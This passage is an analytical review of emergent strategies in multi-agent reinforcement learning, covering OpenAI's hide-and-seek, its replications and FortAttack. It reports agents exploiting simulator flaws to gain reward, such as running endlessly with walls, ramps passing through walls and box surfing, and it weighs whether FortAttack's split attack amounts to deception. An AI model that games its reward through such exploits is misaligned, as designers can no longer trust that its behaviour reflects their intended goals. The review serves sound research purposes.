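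The last result is the most surprising, since these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt. They suggest that the advantage on three of the tests came from reusing learned features, such as ways of representing objects, while the other two would have required reusing whole skills. The hiders' building may therefore be closely tied to the situation in which they learned it, with teammates around and seekers about to move, rather than based on a general concept of a shelter.

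### Running forever and other exploits

Some of the agents' most effective tactics relied on flaws in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, reports that the early version of hide-and-seek had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won because they had a head start and endless space. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving the play area.

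In the enclosed arena, hiders also exploited an error in how the simulator handled contact between objects. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach, which had the same effect as locking it.

Box surfing also depends on how the simulator moves agents. An agent's movement action applies a force to its body without pushing against anything else, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent holds the box it is standing on, both move together. A person standing on a crate could not slide it any distance by pulling on it, because each pull would also push the person the other way. To keep moving, the person would have to push against the ground.

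Dharna and colleagues distinguish such exploits from cases in which an agent takes advantage of a badly chosen reward. The seekers were rewarded for seeing hiders, and surfing did let them see hiders, but the designers had wrongly assumed that locking the ramps left no way into the fort. For the agents, climbing a ramp and surfing on a box are the same kind of discovery, because both are sequences of actions that lead to more reward under the rules the simulator actually applies. Whether surfing counts as a strategy or a bug depends on what the designers had in mind. OpenAI lists it among the six strategies but admits that it had not known the environment supported all of them.

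Surfing is strong evidence that nobody scripted the behaviour, because nobody knew that it was possible. But the trick would not work outside a simulator, so it is weak evidence that similar training would produce useful tactics in the real world.

### Is any of this deception?

Hide-and-seek meets one condition for deception that FortAttack does not. The seekers have limited sight and a memory, so they could in principle act on an outdated or false picture of the arena, but none of the six stages requires them to.

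The hiders' reward depends on whether a seeker has them in view, regardless of what the seeker expects or remembers. The endless runners are the clearest example, because a seeker could track the moving wall and, if it were able to reason, know exactly who was behind it, yet the hider was still rewarded. A closed fort also reveals where the hiders probably are, since there is no need to protect an empty space. The hiders withhold something from their opponents, as did the robots that stopped lighting up near food, but the robots withheld information about where the food was, while hiders in a fort only block the view.

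A deceptive hider might build an empty fort and hide behind a wall elsewhere, so that the seekers attack the fort in the false belief that the hider is inside. But when a locked fort already keeps every hider out of sight, a decoy earns no extra reward and uses up boxes. The designers rewarded hiding itself, so only the use of boxes to hide is emergent.

The seekers' tactics are easier to classify. Using a ramp to climb over the wall of a fort is sneaking in the sense used here, even though the seeker doesn't try to stay unnoticed. Surfing on a box to get over the wall is the same tactic. The hiders block the first route by locking the ramps, and later block the second by locking the boxes. Neither side uses a diversion in these exchanges.

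Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which the hiders have to protect food from the seekers. The hiders learned to trap the seekers, using their building skills on their opponents as well as on what they were guarding. This is still physical control, since a trapped seeker may know precisely where the food is and be unable to get there. Finding hiders that mislead seekers would probably require an arena in which walls and traps are less effective, so that influencing where the seekers look becomes worth the effort.

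### Repeating the experiment

Later researchers reproduced some of the six stages by different means. In the closest repetition, Mei, Fu and colleagues (*SRL*, 2023) built a system for spreading reinforcement learning across many computers. They used the same arena, network and PPO settings as the original study and obtained four stages, from chasing to ramp locking. Their system reached ramp locking up to three times faster than OpenAI's when CPUs ran the policy, and up to five times faster when GPUs did. They attribute the gain to higher throughput and to fresher training data, which also reduced the number of games needed. The comparison is not quite even, however, because OpenAI never disclosed how much hardware it used.

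Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the playground, so the hiders had to search a larger area for boxes and ramps in the same 96 steps. Ramp locking, the fourth stage, still appeared, but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. Doubling the resources to more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end graphics processors halved the training time in one configuration but helped little in the other. Yi Wu worked on both this study and the original, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

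Wu also co-wrote a study that reduced the experience needed, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It begins with a simple game to show why such training is slow. Two players play rock-paper-scissors for up to $n$ rounds, and the first player earns a reward only by winning all of them. If both play at random, this happens with probability $(1/3)^n$, or about once in 59,000 games for ten rounds. Most games end long before the later rounds, so the players hardly ever practise them. If training can start at the last round and work backwards, the experience needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $3^n$.

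A seeker that has to find, move, align and climb a ramp faces a similar problem. Chen and colleagues therefore saved positions from earlier games and started 70 percent of the training games from them. They chose a position $s$ with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w(s)=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_i\left[V_i^{\text{new}}(s)-V_i^{\text{old}}(s)\right]\right)^2+\text{Var}_i\left[V_i(s)\right].$$

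Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two sides' estimates of the outcome from that position, with the sign of one reversed so that they should agree. The first term is large when the estimates have changed recently, the second is large when the two sides disagree, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A large value of either term indicates that there is still something to learn about the position. During the fort-building stage, the method mostly chose positions with the hiders already inside the room. During the ramp-use stage, it favoured positions with the seeker close to the walls and therefore likely to use the ramp.

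With this method, the agents went through all four stages of a simplified game in half as many samples as with ordinary self-play. The simplified game has two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. It cannot show whether the later stages would follow, because once the hiders have locked the only box in the doorway, the seeker has nothing to surf on. But the result suggests that the original study needed so many games partly because it always started from the beginning, and that agents could discover these tactics in fewer.

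*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is a weaker case. Its agents can fly, which makes ramps pointless, and the hiders protect themselves by blocking doors and windows. The study reports running, chasing and fort building, with forts appearing after 2.3 million steps where OpenAI supposedly needed 25 million. But the 25 million in the original are episodes of 240 steps each, or about six billion steps. Kamal and colleagues needed far fewer steps because they gave the agents much more help. They rewarded hiders for closing an opening, provided one movable object for each opening, and raised the difficulty through four levels. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders learned only to run away. Because fort building was directly rewarded, the result is little evidence of whether competition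 alone would produce it. These agents also exploited their simulator. Seekers passed through walls when something hit them at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to reduce the penalty for a collision.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the research group MirroS, describes the most recent version, in which the players are pretrained AI models with broad knowledge of the world rather than new networks trained by trial and error. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker takes over. Each player sees only first-person images, which a video model generates from the geometry of the simulated scene. The players act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and writes down lessons for later rounds. By round 4, the hiders had built a shelter with movable panels, and by round 10, the seekers had carried a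 ramp to a wall and climbed over the wall. When one leap fell short, a seeker moved the ramp closer and tried again.

Ten rounds are 50 games, whereas ramp use took about 100 million episodes to emerge in the original study. *AgentGarten* cautions against using these numbers to compare learning efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with random network weights and had to learn even how objects move. A pretrained model was trained on text about forts, ramps and hiding places, and quite possibly about the 2019 experiment itself. Its main difficulty is carrying out a known idea with imperfect vision and clumsy controls. Shelters appeared before ramp use, as in 2019, but a single recorded run cannot establish that the seekers started using ramps because of the shelters. No box surfing is reported for this run or for any of the other three reimplementations.

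## 2020: the rules, rewards and network of the attacker-guard game

Unlike hide-and-seek, FortAttack has no movable boxes or places to hide. Deka and Sycara adopted the idea from hide-and-seek that two competing teams can set each other increasingly hard problems, but they criticised the enormous amount of computing it used. They wanted a game that could run on an ordinary laptop and a network that keeps working when agents die mid-game. In the master's thesis *On Combining Reinforcement Learning & Adversarial Training*, Deka (2021) presents the game as a response to several limitations of earlier multi-agent environments.

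### The arena and its rules

The fort is a semicircle in the middle of the top edge. Five guards start at random positions near it, and five attackers start at random positions near the bottom. Later users of the game describe an arena 1.6 units wide and 2 units high, with a fort of radius 0.3. The attackers start in the bottom tenth and the guards in the top tenth, so an attacker must travel at least 1.5 units to reach the fort. The fort occupies 0.6 units of the top edge, which leaves a gap of 0.5 on either side. If the guards block only the front, an attacker can go around them and enter from the side.

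The attackers win as soon as one of them reaches the fort. The guards win if they kill all the attackers or keep them out until time runs out. These conditions favor the attackers, because the guards have to stop every one of them. If the guards stopped each of five attackers with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, they would hold the fort in only $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, of games. Attackers who arrive together may do better still, since the guards have to divide their fire. In the three-against-three version in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the game also ends when either team has lost all its members.

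Each agent carries a laser that kills an opponent inside its beam, which covers a zone in front of the agent and turns with it. Deka and Sycara list seven actions: accelerating in one of four directions, rotating by a fixed angle either way, and doing nothing. They leave out shooting, which looks like an oversight because the agents do shoot and the rewards depend on it. Later papers that use the game, including Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2023), list shooting as an eighth action.

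An agent chooses only one action per time step, so a guard that fires cannot turn or accelerate in the same step. Turning round may take several steps, and a guard can't reverse direction at once because the movement actions change its velocity rather than its position. A guard that has moved and turned towards the right will therefore be slow to respond to an attacker on the left, even if it has observed the attacker there all along.

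Every agent observes the position, orientation and velocity of all the others, so a guard can tell which way an attacker's laser points. Deka and Sycara justify this by the small size of the arena and suggest that each agent's observations could instead be limited to its own neighbourhood. To study hidden opponents, Dodampegama and Sridharan had to add a "forest" that conceals any agent inside it.

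### Nine rewards

Deka and Sycara give the sign and rough size of each reward, such as "small" or "high", but no numbers. The table lists the events in the same order as their paper.

| Event | Reward for guards | Reward for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A guard leaves the fort | Negative for that guard | None |
| A guard returns to the fort | Positive for that guard | None |
| An attacker moves closer to the fort | None | Small positive for that attacker |
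| An attacker moves away from the fort | None | Small negative for that attacker |
| A guard hits an attacker | Positive for the shooter | Negative for the victim |
| An attacker hits a guard | Negative for the victim | Positive for the shooter |
| A shot hits no opponent | Low negative for a guard that fired | Larger negative for an attacker that fired |
| All attackers are dead | High positive for every living guard | High negative for the attacker or attackers killed last |
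| An attacker reaches the fort | High negative for every living guard | High positive for that attacker |

The first four rows are shaping rewards. The pair for guards ties them to the fort, so a guard that goes out to meet the attackers pays for it at first and has to recover the cost through hits or a better defence. The pair for attackers draws them towards the fort. If this reward is proportional to the distance gained, with a factor $c$, and $d_t$ is the attacker's distance from the fort at step $t$, the total over $T$ steps is

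$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}c\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)=c\,(d_0-d_T).$$

The attacker's total shaping reward depends only on where it starts and ends up, because everything in between cancels. A detour or a pause therefore does not lower the total, except that discounting makes later points worth slightly less. The shaping reward gives attackers a destination but leaves open the route and the timing, which sneaking depends on.

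The next two rows reward a hit and penalise the victim. Together with the price of a miss, they determine how freely an agent should fire. If a hit earns $h$, a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and a shot hits with probability $p$, firing pays on average when

$$p\,h-(1-p)\,c_{\text{miss}}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{h+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Later researchers who trained a new guard for this game gave it 3 points for a hit and deducted 0.1 for shooting. With $h=3$ and $c_{\text{miss}}=0.1$, the threshold is about 3 percent, so a guard gains from firing even if twenty-five shots miss for each one that hits. With a penalty of 1 per miss, the threshold would rise to 25 percent. These are not Deka and Sycara's values, but they show why a small penalty for misses makes it attractive for guards to fire almost continuously, as they did early in training. The calculation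 leaves out what else the guard could have done in that step, which matters more once attackers come from several sides.

Deka and Sycara penalized attackers more than guards for a missed shot because the attackers otherwise always won, and a team that loses whatever it tries gets little guidance on what to change. But the higher penalty also affects the attackers' tactics, since it gives them a reason to find a way past the guards instead of shooting them. The sneaking is still unscripted, but the designers had made shooting, its main alternative, less attractive.

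The last two rows concern the outcome, but they omit one of the ways to win. Guards who keep the attackers out of the fort until the game ends avoid the penalty for letting one in, but they get no bonus. Killing all the attackers earns a bonus, so the rewards favour active defence over waiting for time to run out. The later researchers gave their new guard an explicit reward for holding out until the end of the game.

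All living guards gain or lose together, but only the attacker that enters the fort gets the high reward for doing so. An attacker that draws fire and dies on the right is penalized for being hit and gets nothing if a teammate enters on the left. If training credits each agent with its own rewards, as the table suggests, attackers have no reason to sacrifice themselves for the team.

Five agents that each pursue their own reward could therefore produce the diversion in the opening scene, though a viewer would naturally describe it as teamwork. Each attacker on the right earns points for approaching and has some chance of getting in, so it need not be a deliberate decoy. The one on the left may wait because waiting improves its own chances.

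Rewards in hide-and-seek were zero-sum between the teams, but those in FortAttack are not. If an attacker gets in while all five guards are alive, the attacker receives a high reward and each of the five guards receives a high penalty. An agent that misses a shot is penalized, and no other agent benefits.

### From ten states to one action

The number of living agents changes during a game, which is a problem for MADDPG and similar methods because a critic that takes in every agent's actions needs a fixed number of agents. Deka and Sycara instead use a graph neural network, in which each agent is a node that gathers information from the others. Their network has one layer for opponents and another for teammates.

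Take guard 1, with four teammates and five attackers. Its state $X_1$ consists of its position, orientation and velocity. A small network $f_{\theta_a}$ turns this state into an embedding, a list of $d_1$ numbers that later layers can use. Another network, $f_{\theta_b}$, does the same for each attacker $j$:

$$h_1=f_{\theta_a}(X_1),\qquad h_j^{\text{opp}}=f_{\theta_b}(X_j^{\text{opp}}).$$

The guard then scores each attacker by multiplying the two embeddings number by number, adding up the products and dividing by $d_1$. An exponential formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

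$$\hat\psi_{1j}=\frac{1}{d_1}\langle h_1,h_j^{\text{opp}}\rangle,\qquad \psi_{1j}=\frac{\exp(\hat\psi_{1j})}{\sum_m\exp(\hat\psi_{1m})}.$$

If four attackers score 0.2 and the fifth scores 1.5, the exponentials are about 1.22 for each of the four and 4.48 for the fifth, for a total of 9.37. Dividing by the total gives each of the four a weight of about 0.13 and the fifth a weight of 0.48. If the fifth attacker dies, the other four get 0.25 each because their scores are equal, and the calculation still works without any change to the network.

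The weights determine how much each attacker contributes to a joint summary of the opposition:

$$e_1=\sum_j\psi_{1j}\,h_j^{\text{opp}}.$$

This is the attention mechanism from hide-and-seek without the mask, because every agent is visible. The weights add up to 1, so an attacker's weight falls whenever another's score rises, even if nothing about the first attacker has changed. Despite the name "attention", a weight of 0.13 doesn't mean that the guard is ignoring the attacker, because the attacker's embedding still contributes to the summary and later layers may respond strongly to it.

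A weighted average also loses information about how many attackers there are. If five attackers had the same position, orientation and velocity, each would get a weight of 0.2, and $e_1$ would be identical to the summary for a single attacker in that state. The summary can therefore represent the attackers' positions better than their number. In real games the attackers' states differ, so the loss is only partial.

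The guard joins its own embedding and the summary into a longer vector, $H_1^0=[h_1,e_1]$, of length $d_2$. The second layer applies the same procedure to the teammates. In round $k$, the guard scores each teammate $i$, turns the scores into weights and forms a weighted sum, which a third network $f_{\theta_c}$ processes:

$$\phi_{1i}=\frac{\exp(H_1^k\cdot H_i^k/d_2)}{\sum_{m\neq1}\exp(H_1^k\cdot H_m^k/d_2)},\qquad H_1^{k+1}=f_{\theta_c}\Big(\sum_{i\neq1}\phi_{1i}H_i^k\Big).$$

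Several rounds would let information travel from neighbour to neighbour if agents could observe only those close by.

Read literally, the published equations for this layer have two gaps. First, they compute a teammate's starting vector from that teammate's state alone, which would make it shorter than $H_1^0$ and leave the product of the two undefined. Deka and Sycara describe all agents as symmetric, so each teammate's vector presumably also includes that teammate's summary of the attackers. Second, the sum leaves out the guard's own vector $H_1^k$, so the guard's position would influence its action only indirectly, for example through the weights. Networks of this type usually pass an agent's own vector on together with the sum, and the paper's description of the step as an update of the agent's embedding suggests that this one does too.

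After $K$ rounds, a final network $f_{\theta_d}$, the action head, produces one number for each available action $\alpha_m$. These numbers become probabilities, from which the agent draws its action:

$$\pi(\alpha_m\mid O_1)=\text{softmax}\big(f_{\theta_d}(H_1^K)\big)_m .$$

Here $O_1$ stands for the states of all the agents that guard 1 observes. Deka and Sycara call the last function a sigmoid, but the formula above uses the softmax because separate sigmoid outputs need not add up to 1.

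Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, a FortAttack agent has no memory, because nothing in these equations carries over from one time step to the next. It acts only on the current positions, orientations and velocities, so it cannot recall that an attacker has been waiting on the left for fifty steps or that a similar charge on the right was a diversion earlier in the game. Since a guard can't act on outdated information, any wrong response comes from how the network evaluates the current situation.

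### Identical agents in different roles

A team's trainable parameters are those of its four networks, $\theta_a$, $\theta_b$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$. Agents share them, so the same $f_{\theta_b}$ processes all five attackers and would process a sixth.

An ordinary network that receives all the states side by side needs more weights in its first layer for each additional agent. If a state consists of five numbers (two for position, one for orientation and two for velocity), ten agents supply 50 inputs. A first layer of 128 units then needs 6,400 connection weights, and each further agent adds 640. A first layer of the same width in $f_{\theta_b}$ has 640 weights for any number of attackers. The ordinary network also has to learn separately that an attacker in the third slot is as dangerous as one in the fourth, while $f_{\theta_b}$ applies what it learns about one attacker to all of them.

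The amount of calculation still grows with the number of agents, because each of $n$ agents scores the other $n-1$. Assuming one round of attention among teammates, that makes 90 scores per round of decisions for ten agents and 9,900 for a hundred. Deka and Sycara regard being able to train on a laptop as a sign that the approach scales well, but the results in their 2020 paper come from games with ten agents.

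Agents with identical networks can behave differently because they receive different inputs. Each agent's own state enters through $h_1$, and its teammates' states enter through the second layer. An attacker on the far left and one in a group on the right therefore compute different vectors and can assign very different probabilities to advancing.

Random starting positions make it unlikely that two attackers face exactly the same situation. Even if they do, they can diverge because their actions are chosen at random. Suppose the shared policy gives each of two attackers in equivalent positions a 50 percent probability of advancing and the same probability of waiting. Half the time, one will advance and the other will wait. Their positions will then differ, so the policy can give them different action probabilities.

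An agent's role therefore depends on its situation, and Deka and Sycara point out that any agent can take over another's role during play. If a guard on the left dies, the guard now best placed to replace it has the same network, so it needs no extra training. The shared network doesn't guarantee a quick or successful handover, because the replacement still has to travel there and the policy must have learned to move it there.

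Deka and Sycara also describe a way to build in different roles deliberately. A team could share the lower layers of the network but use several action heads, such as one for aggressive guards and one for defensive guards. This would make specialisation easier, but the agents would no longer be fully interchangeable, as they are under a single shared policy. Deka and Sycara kept the heads identical to find out whether differences would emerge anyway.

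### Training on a laptop

PPO updates the guards' network and the attackers' network separately. While all ten agents are alive, each moment gives each network five training examples, one from each teammate's point of view, though they overlap because they describe the same situation.

Deka and Sycara trained the agents on a laptop with an i7 processor and a GTX 1060 graphics card. Training took one to two days, even though they ran only one copy of the game at a time. The learning algorithm builds on an existing program called marl_transfer, according to *Emergent Multiagent Strategies*, their public code repository (Deka and Sycara, 2020). The repository also contains trained policies from several stages of training, so others can watch or reuse them without repeating the run.

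The hide-and-seek agents took a similar time to learn ramp defence, but they trained on a far more powerful system. FortAttack needs less compute partly because its agents don't have to learn how objects behave or remember what has gone out of view. Its shaping rewards also give attackers useful feedback from their first steps, long before any of them gets into the fort.

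## 2020: how flashing, sneaking, spreading and diversion appeared in training

During the one to two days of training, the advantage in FortAttack shifted back and forth between attackers and guards. Deka and Sycara plotted each team's reward over time and linked the peaks and troughs to six phases, which they call random behaviour, flash laser, sneak, spread and flash, deceive, and spread smartly. This plot and a few sample games are most of the evidence for how the tactics arose.

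### What the reward curves show

For each team, the plot gives the average reward per agent and game against the number of steps played. Rewards from single games fluctuate, so Deka and Sycara smoothed both curves with a Gaussian filter. If $r(s)$ is the reward at step $s$ of training, the smoothed value is

$$\tilde r(t)=\frac{\sum_s r(s)\,e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_s e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

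Each point is therefore a weighted average of nearby results, and $\sigma$ sets the width of that average. Smoothing makes slow swings easier to see but flattens the effect of any short-lived tactic. The paper does not give $\sigma$, so smoothing may have hidden brief phases between the six.

The two curves are roughly mirror images, since one team's win is the other's defeat, but they cannot match exactly because the two teams' rewards do not cancel out. For example, if one attacker earns 10 points for entering the fort and each of five living guards loses 10, the five attackers gain an average of 2 points each, while the guards lose an average of 10. The direction of a curve is therefore more informative than its height relative to the other team's.

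A peak in the guards' curve marks the point where the attackers' counter-tactic starts to work and the guards' results stop improving. This can happen long after the guards' tactic first appeared. The snapshots in the plot come from such turning points, so they show each tactic at its most successful and leave out the transitions.

Rewards can show which team is doing better but not how, as was also true in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues counted moved and locked objects to track how the teams in that game played. Deka and Sycara give no comparable measurements, such as the spacing between guards or the number of shots per hit, and illustrate each tactic with one sampled sequence of images.

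### From random fire to smart spreading

At first, the agents moved and fired at random. The attackers then learned to approach the fort, which their shaping reward encouraged. The guards' first effective defence was to stand in front of the fort and fire their beams continuously, killing any attacker who came that way.

According to *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, these guards flashed their lasers regardless of how the attackers moved. A guard that fires at every step cannot turn or accelerate, so these guards could kill attackers in front of the fort but could not follow one around the side.

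In the third phase, the attackers approached from all directions. Some died, but one got in from the side. This did not require coordination. If the guards cover only the front, attackers who take different routes will sometimes find a side open, and the reward for entering makes that route more likely in later games.

The guards then learned to spread out while they flashed, and killed the attackers before any could slip in. But the wider they spread, the more ground each guard had to cover. Five guards spaced evenly across the fort's 0.6 units would each have to cover 0.12 units, while across the arena's full 1.6 units each would have to cover 0.32. If one of them then moves over to help a neighbour, it leaves a large gap.

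The fifth phase is the split attack described at the start of this account, with most of the attackers on the right and one waiting on the left. The diversion that Deka and Sycara describe can only work on guards that respond to what attackers do. Later users disagree about whether the spread-out guards did. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes them as similar to the earlier flashing guards except for their positions, which suggests that they also fired regardless of the attackers' movements. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* describes guards that were willing to move out a little and tried to shoot when attackers were nearby, so attackers could draw them away. The guards also kept learning, so those that faced the split attack may have been more responsive than those of the fourth phase.

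In the last phase, the guards spread "smartly", covering a wider region and again killing the attackers before they could get in. Deka and Sycara do not explain what made this spread smarter than the earlier one. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* reports that these guards, unlike the earlier ones, fired only to kill. Firing less left them more steps for turning and moving, which may have helped as much as their positions did.

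Deka and Sycara present each phase as a response to the one before. The order of the phases fits this explanation but does not prove it, as with the stages of hide-and-seek. One could test it by stopping the guards' training in the flashing phase while continuing to train the attackers. If the attackers still learned the split attack, they did not need the guards to spread out first.

### Five saved checkpoints

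Deka and Sycara's public repository contains the policies from five points in the training run. The table matches them, in order, to the phases in the paper.

| Checkpoint | Label in the repository | Phase in the paper | Behaviour according to *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Flash laser strategy of guards | Flash laser | Guards stand in front of the fort and shoot continuously; attackers try to approach |
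| 650 | Sneaking strategy of attackers | Sneak | Guards stay near the fort and shoot at nearby attackers; attackers try to sneak in from all sides |
| 1240 | Spreading and flashing strategy of attackers | Spread and flash, by guards | Guards spread out and move out a little; attackers try to sneak in from all sides |
| 1600 | Sneaking strategy of attackers | Deceive | Guards spread and move further out; some attackers approach and shoot guards, others wait for a chance |
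| 2520 | Smartly spreading strategy of guards | Spread smartly | Not used |

The flashing defence was in place by about checkpoint 220, less than a tenth of the way to 2520. The longest gap, about 920, is between the split attack and the smart spreading. This may mean the split attack was hard to counter, but the gap could also contain other phases that the smoothing hid.

Two of the repository's labels do not match the paper. The label for checkpoint 1240 describes attackers spreading and flashing, but in the paper the guards do this. The label is probably a slip, since the later users also describe guards that spread out. Checkpoint 1600 has the same label as checkpoint 650, "Sneaking strategy of attackers", where the paper has "deceive". The two names are compatible because the lone attacker does sneak in, but "sneaking" does not imply that the other attackers caused the opening. The repository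 refers readers to the paper for details, so the label is not a retraction of the paper's description.

In the paper's account of this phase, the guards shoot at the attackers on the right. Later descriptions of checkpoint 1600 add that the attackers also shoot at the guards, and Dodampegama and Sridharan write that they do so to distract them. But hitting a guard earns an attacker a reward and leaves a gap in the defence, so the attackers have a reason to shoot even if nobody is distracted. The gap matters especially in the later studies, whose games have only three guards.

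*Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning* also reports that the attackers tried to draw the guards away from the fort. The guards at this checkpoint were already willing to move further out than before, so they may have gone forward by themselves, and the attackers may have exploited that habit instead of luring them. It is unclear from the description which happened.

### One guard's attention

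Deka and Sycara support the word "deceive" with the attention weights of one guard, agent 1. In their images, every other agent has a yellow ring, whose size is proportional to the weight that agent 1's network gives it. The sequence for the split attack has three stages:

1. While the attackers are far away, all of them have small rings of roughly equal size.
2. Agent 8 attacks aggressively from the right, and its ring grows. Agent 9 is holding back on the left.
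3. Agent 9 comes close to the fort, and its ring finally grows, but too late for the guard to stop it.

Deka and Sycara write that by then the attackers "had successfully deceived" the guard. The rings do fit a diversion, but they would also fit a guard that simply gives more weight to closer attackers. Suppose the weight of attacker $j$ depended only on its distance $d_j$ from the guard:

$$\psi_{1j}=\frac{e^{-3d_j}}{\sum_m e^{-3d_m}} .$$

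This formula is invented for illustration and does not come from the trained network. The distances in the table are invented too.

| Stage | Distances from the guard | Weight of agent 8 | Weight of agent 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All far away | All five attackers at 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Agent 8 attacks | Agent 8 at 0.4, agent 9 at 1.3, the others at 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Agent 9 arrives | Agents 8 and 9 at 0.4, the others at 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

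The imaginary guard produces the same three stages even though it always knows where every attacker is. Its rule is sensible, because only an attacker near the fort can win within a few steps. But a guard with reasonable priorities can still lose when two attackers arrive from different sides.

The weights always add up to 1, so if agent 8 died in the second stage, agent 9's weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 even if agent 9 did not move. The growing ring around agent 9 could therefore partly reflect the deaths of other attackers. The rings also show only one guard's weights. Another guard may have given agent 9 a high weight much earlier and failed to stop it for some other reason, such as facing the wrong way.

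### Do attention weights explain what a network does?

Researchers who study language have debated how much attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that classify texts and answer questions. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words had influenced the result, and that for many inputs, very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

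Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other possible weights does not make the original ones meaningless. They trained complete models to reach similar predictions with different attention, and found that the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when supplied to a simpler network. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one expects a plausible account of a decision or, more strictly, proof of what caused it.

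*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) removed attention weights and checked whether the model's decision changed. Higher weights tended to belong to more influential parts of the input, but they were an unreliable guide to which parts mattered.

These studies concerned text, but the same caution applies to FortAttack, where an attacker with a small ring can still strongly influence the guard's next action. In a network with only a few agents, one could test this directly by raising the weight of agent 9 at the second stage of the sequence, keeping the positions the same, and checking whether agent 1 becomes more likely to turn or move left. If it does, the low weight helps explain the slow response; otherwise, the rings merely changed at the same time as the behaviour.

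Even a positive result would not show that the attackers on the right caused the low weight, or that the guard would have turned in time if the weight had been higher.

### What the evidence leaves open

The 2020 paper reports no win rates for the six phases. The reward curves are not a substitute, because rewards also depend on hits, misses and movements towards the fort, so a team could improve its average by wasting fewer shots without winning more games. *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning* later reported that the guards won only 7 percent of 100 games when all agents followed the policies from checkpoint 1600. The attackers at that stage were therefore very effective, at least with three players on each side. But the figure does not show how much of their success came from the split attack rather than from shooting guards or simply arriving together.

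The paper also shows only one joint training run. Starting positions and actions are random, so a second run might skip a phase, reverse the order of two phases or produce new tactics. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the split attack is typical of this game or happened by chance.

The paper does not report how often the split attack occurred. One sampled sequence shows that it happened, but not that the attackers relied on it. A pattern that appears in 5 percent of games has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 games. Deka and Sycara do not explain how they chose their sequences.

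*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of perimeter defence by teams of language-model agents, avoids this uncertainty. It fixed the rule for choosing its illustrative episode before producing the videos. The rule selected the first random seed for which every main team had its most common outcome, either a breach of the defended region or no breach. The study reports the rates separately, so readers can tell what is typical.

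Deka and Sycara published another version of their paper in 2021, in the conference proceedings *Advances in Swarm Intelligence*. Its abstract adds that they trained "a large number of agents" on a laptop, but gives no win rates and mentions no repeated runs. It describes different behaviour among identical agents and does not use the word deception. The abstract of Deka's thesis, also from 2021, describes coordination and a division of tasks within the team. The evidence best supports the first description, because the sampled sequence shows attackers with the same network doing different things at the same time. Coordination is a stronger claim because it implies that the attackers adjusted to each other.

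### Simpler explanations

Two of the phases may have simpler explanations, inferred here from the game's rules and rewards. Deka and Sycara neither propose nor test these explanations.

The small penalty for a miss, which makes even unlikely shots worth taking, may explain flashing better than anything the attackers did. These penalties still add up, which can explain why the guards later became more selective. With 3 points gained for a hit and 0.1 lost for a miss, as in the earlier example, forty misses outweigh one hit. A guard that has learned to recognise hopeless shots can therefore increase its reward by not taking them, even if it kills no more attackers. If this explanation is right, guards trained with a higher penalty for misses should flash less or skip the phase.

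The split attack could be a set of separate attempts, of which only the late one succeeds, since no attacker earns anything from a teammate's entry. Suppose an attacker that charges at once has a 10 percent chance of getting in. If it waits, its chance depends on how busy its teammates keep the guards. Let each teammate charge with probability $q$, and let the chance of the waiting attacker be

$$w(q)=0.02+0.10\,q .$$

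Waiting is then better than charging if $q$ is above 0.8, and worse if $q$ is below 0.8. Learning from individual rewards would tend to push the attackers towards $q=0.8$, where both choices pay equally. If five attackers each charge with this probability, exactly one of them waits in

$$5\times 0.2\times 0.8^4\approx 41\%$$

of games. A viewer would often see four attackers go ahead and one stay behind, although in this example no attacker responds to what the others are doing and none of them acts as a decoy.

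The division between left and right could also arise by chance. If each attacker is equally likely to start in either half of the arena, four start on one side and one on the other in 31 percent of games (10 out of 32 cases). Some games in which a lone latecomer gets in will therefore look like a planned attack from two sides.

Parameter sharing is a reason to expect more coordination than this. If one attacker waits on the left while its teammates keep the guards busy, and then gets in, the update to the shared network makes waiting more likely for any attacker that is later in a similar position. Since the network also receives the positions of all teammates, it can learn to make an attacker wait only when the others are attacking, and the attackers would then be coordinating rather than making separate attempts.

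Although the attackers share a network, training may credit each one only with its own rewards. In that case, the lone attacker's waiting counts as a success when it gets in, but the charge of an attacker that died on the right may count as a failure, even though it made the entry possible. Every attacker can therefore learn through the shared network when to wait, but a teammate's entry doesn't reward any of them for acting as a decoy. They would keep charging only because charging brings other rewards, for hits, for approaching and for the occasional entry of their own.

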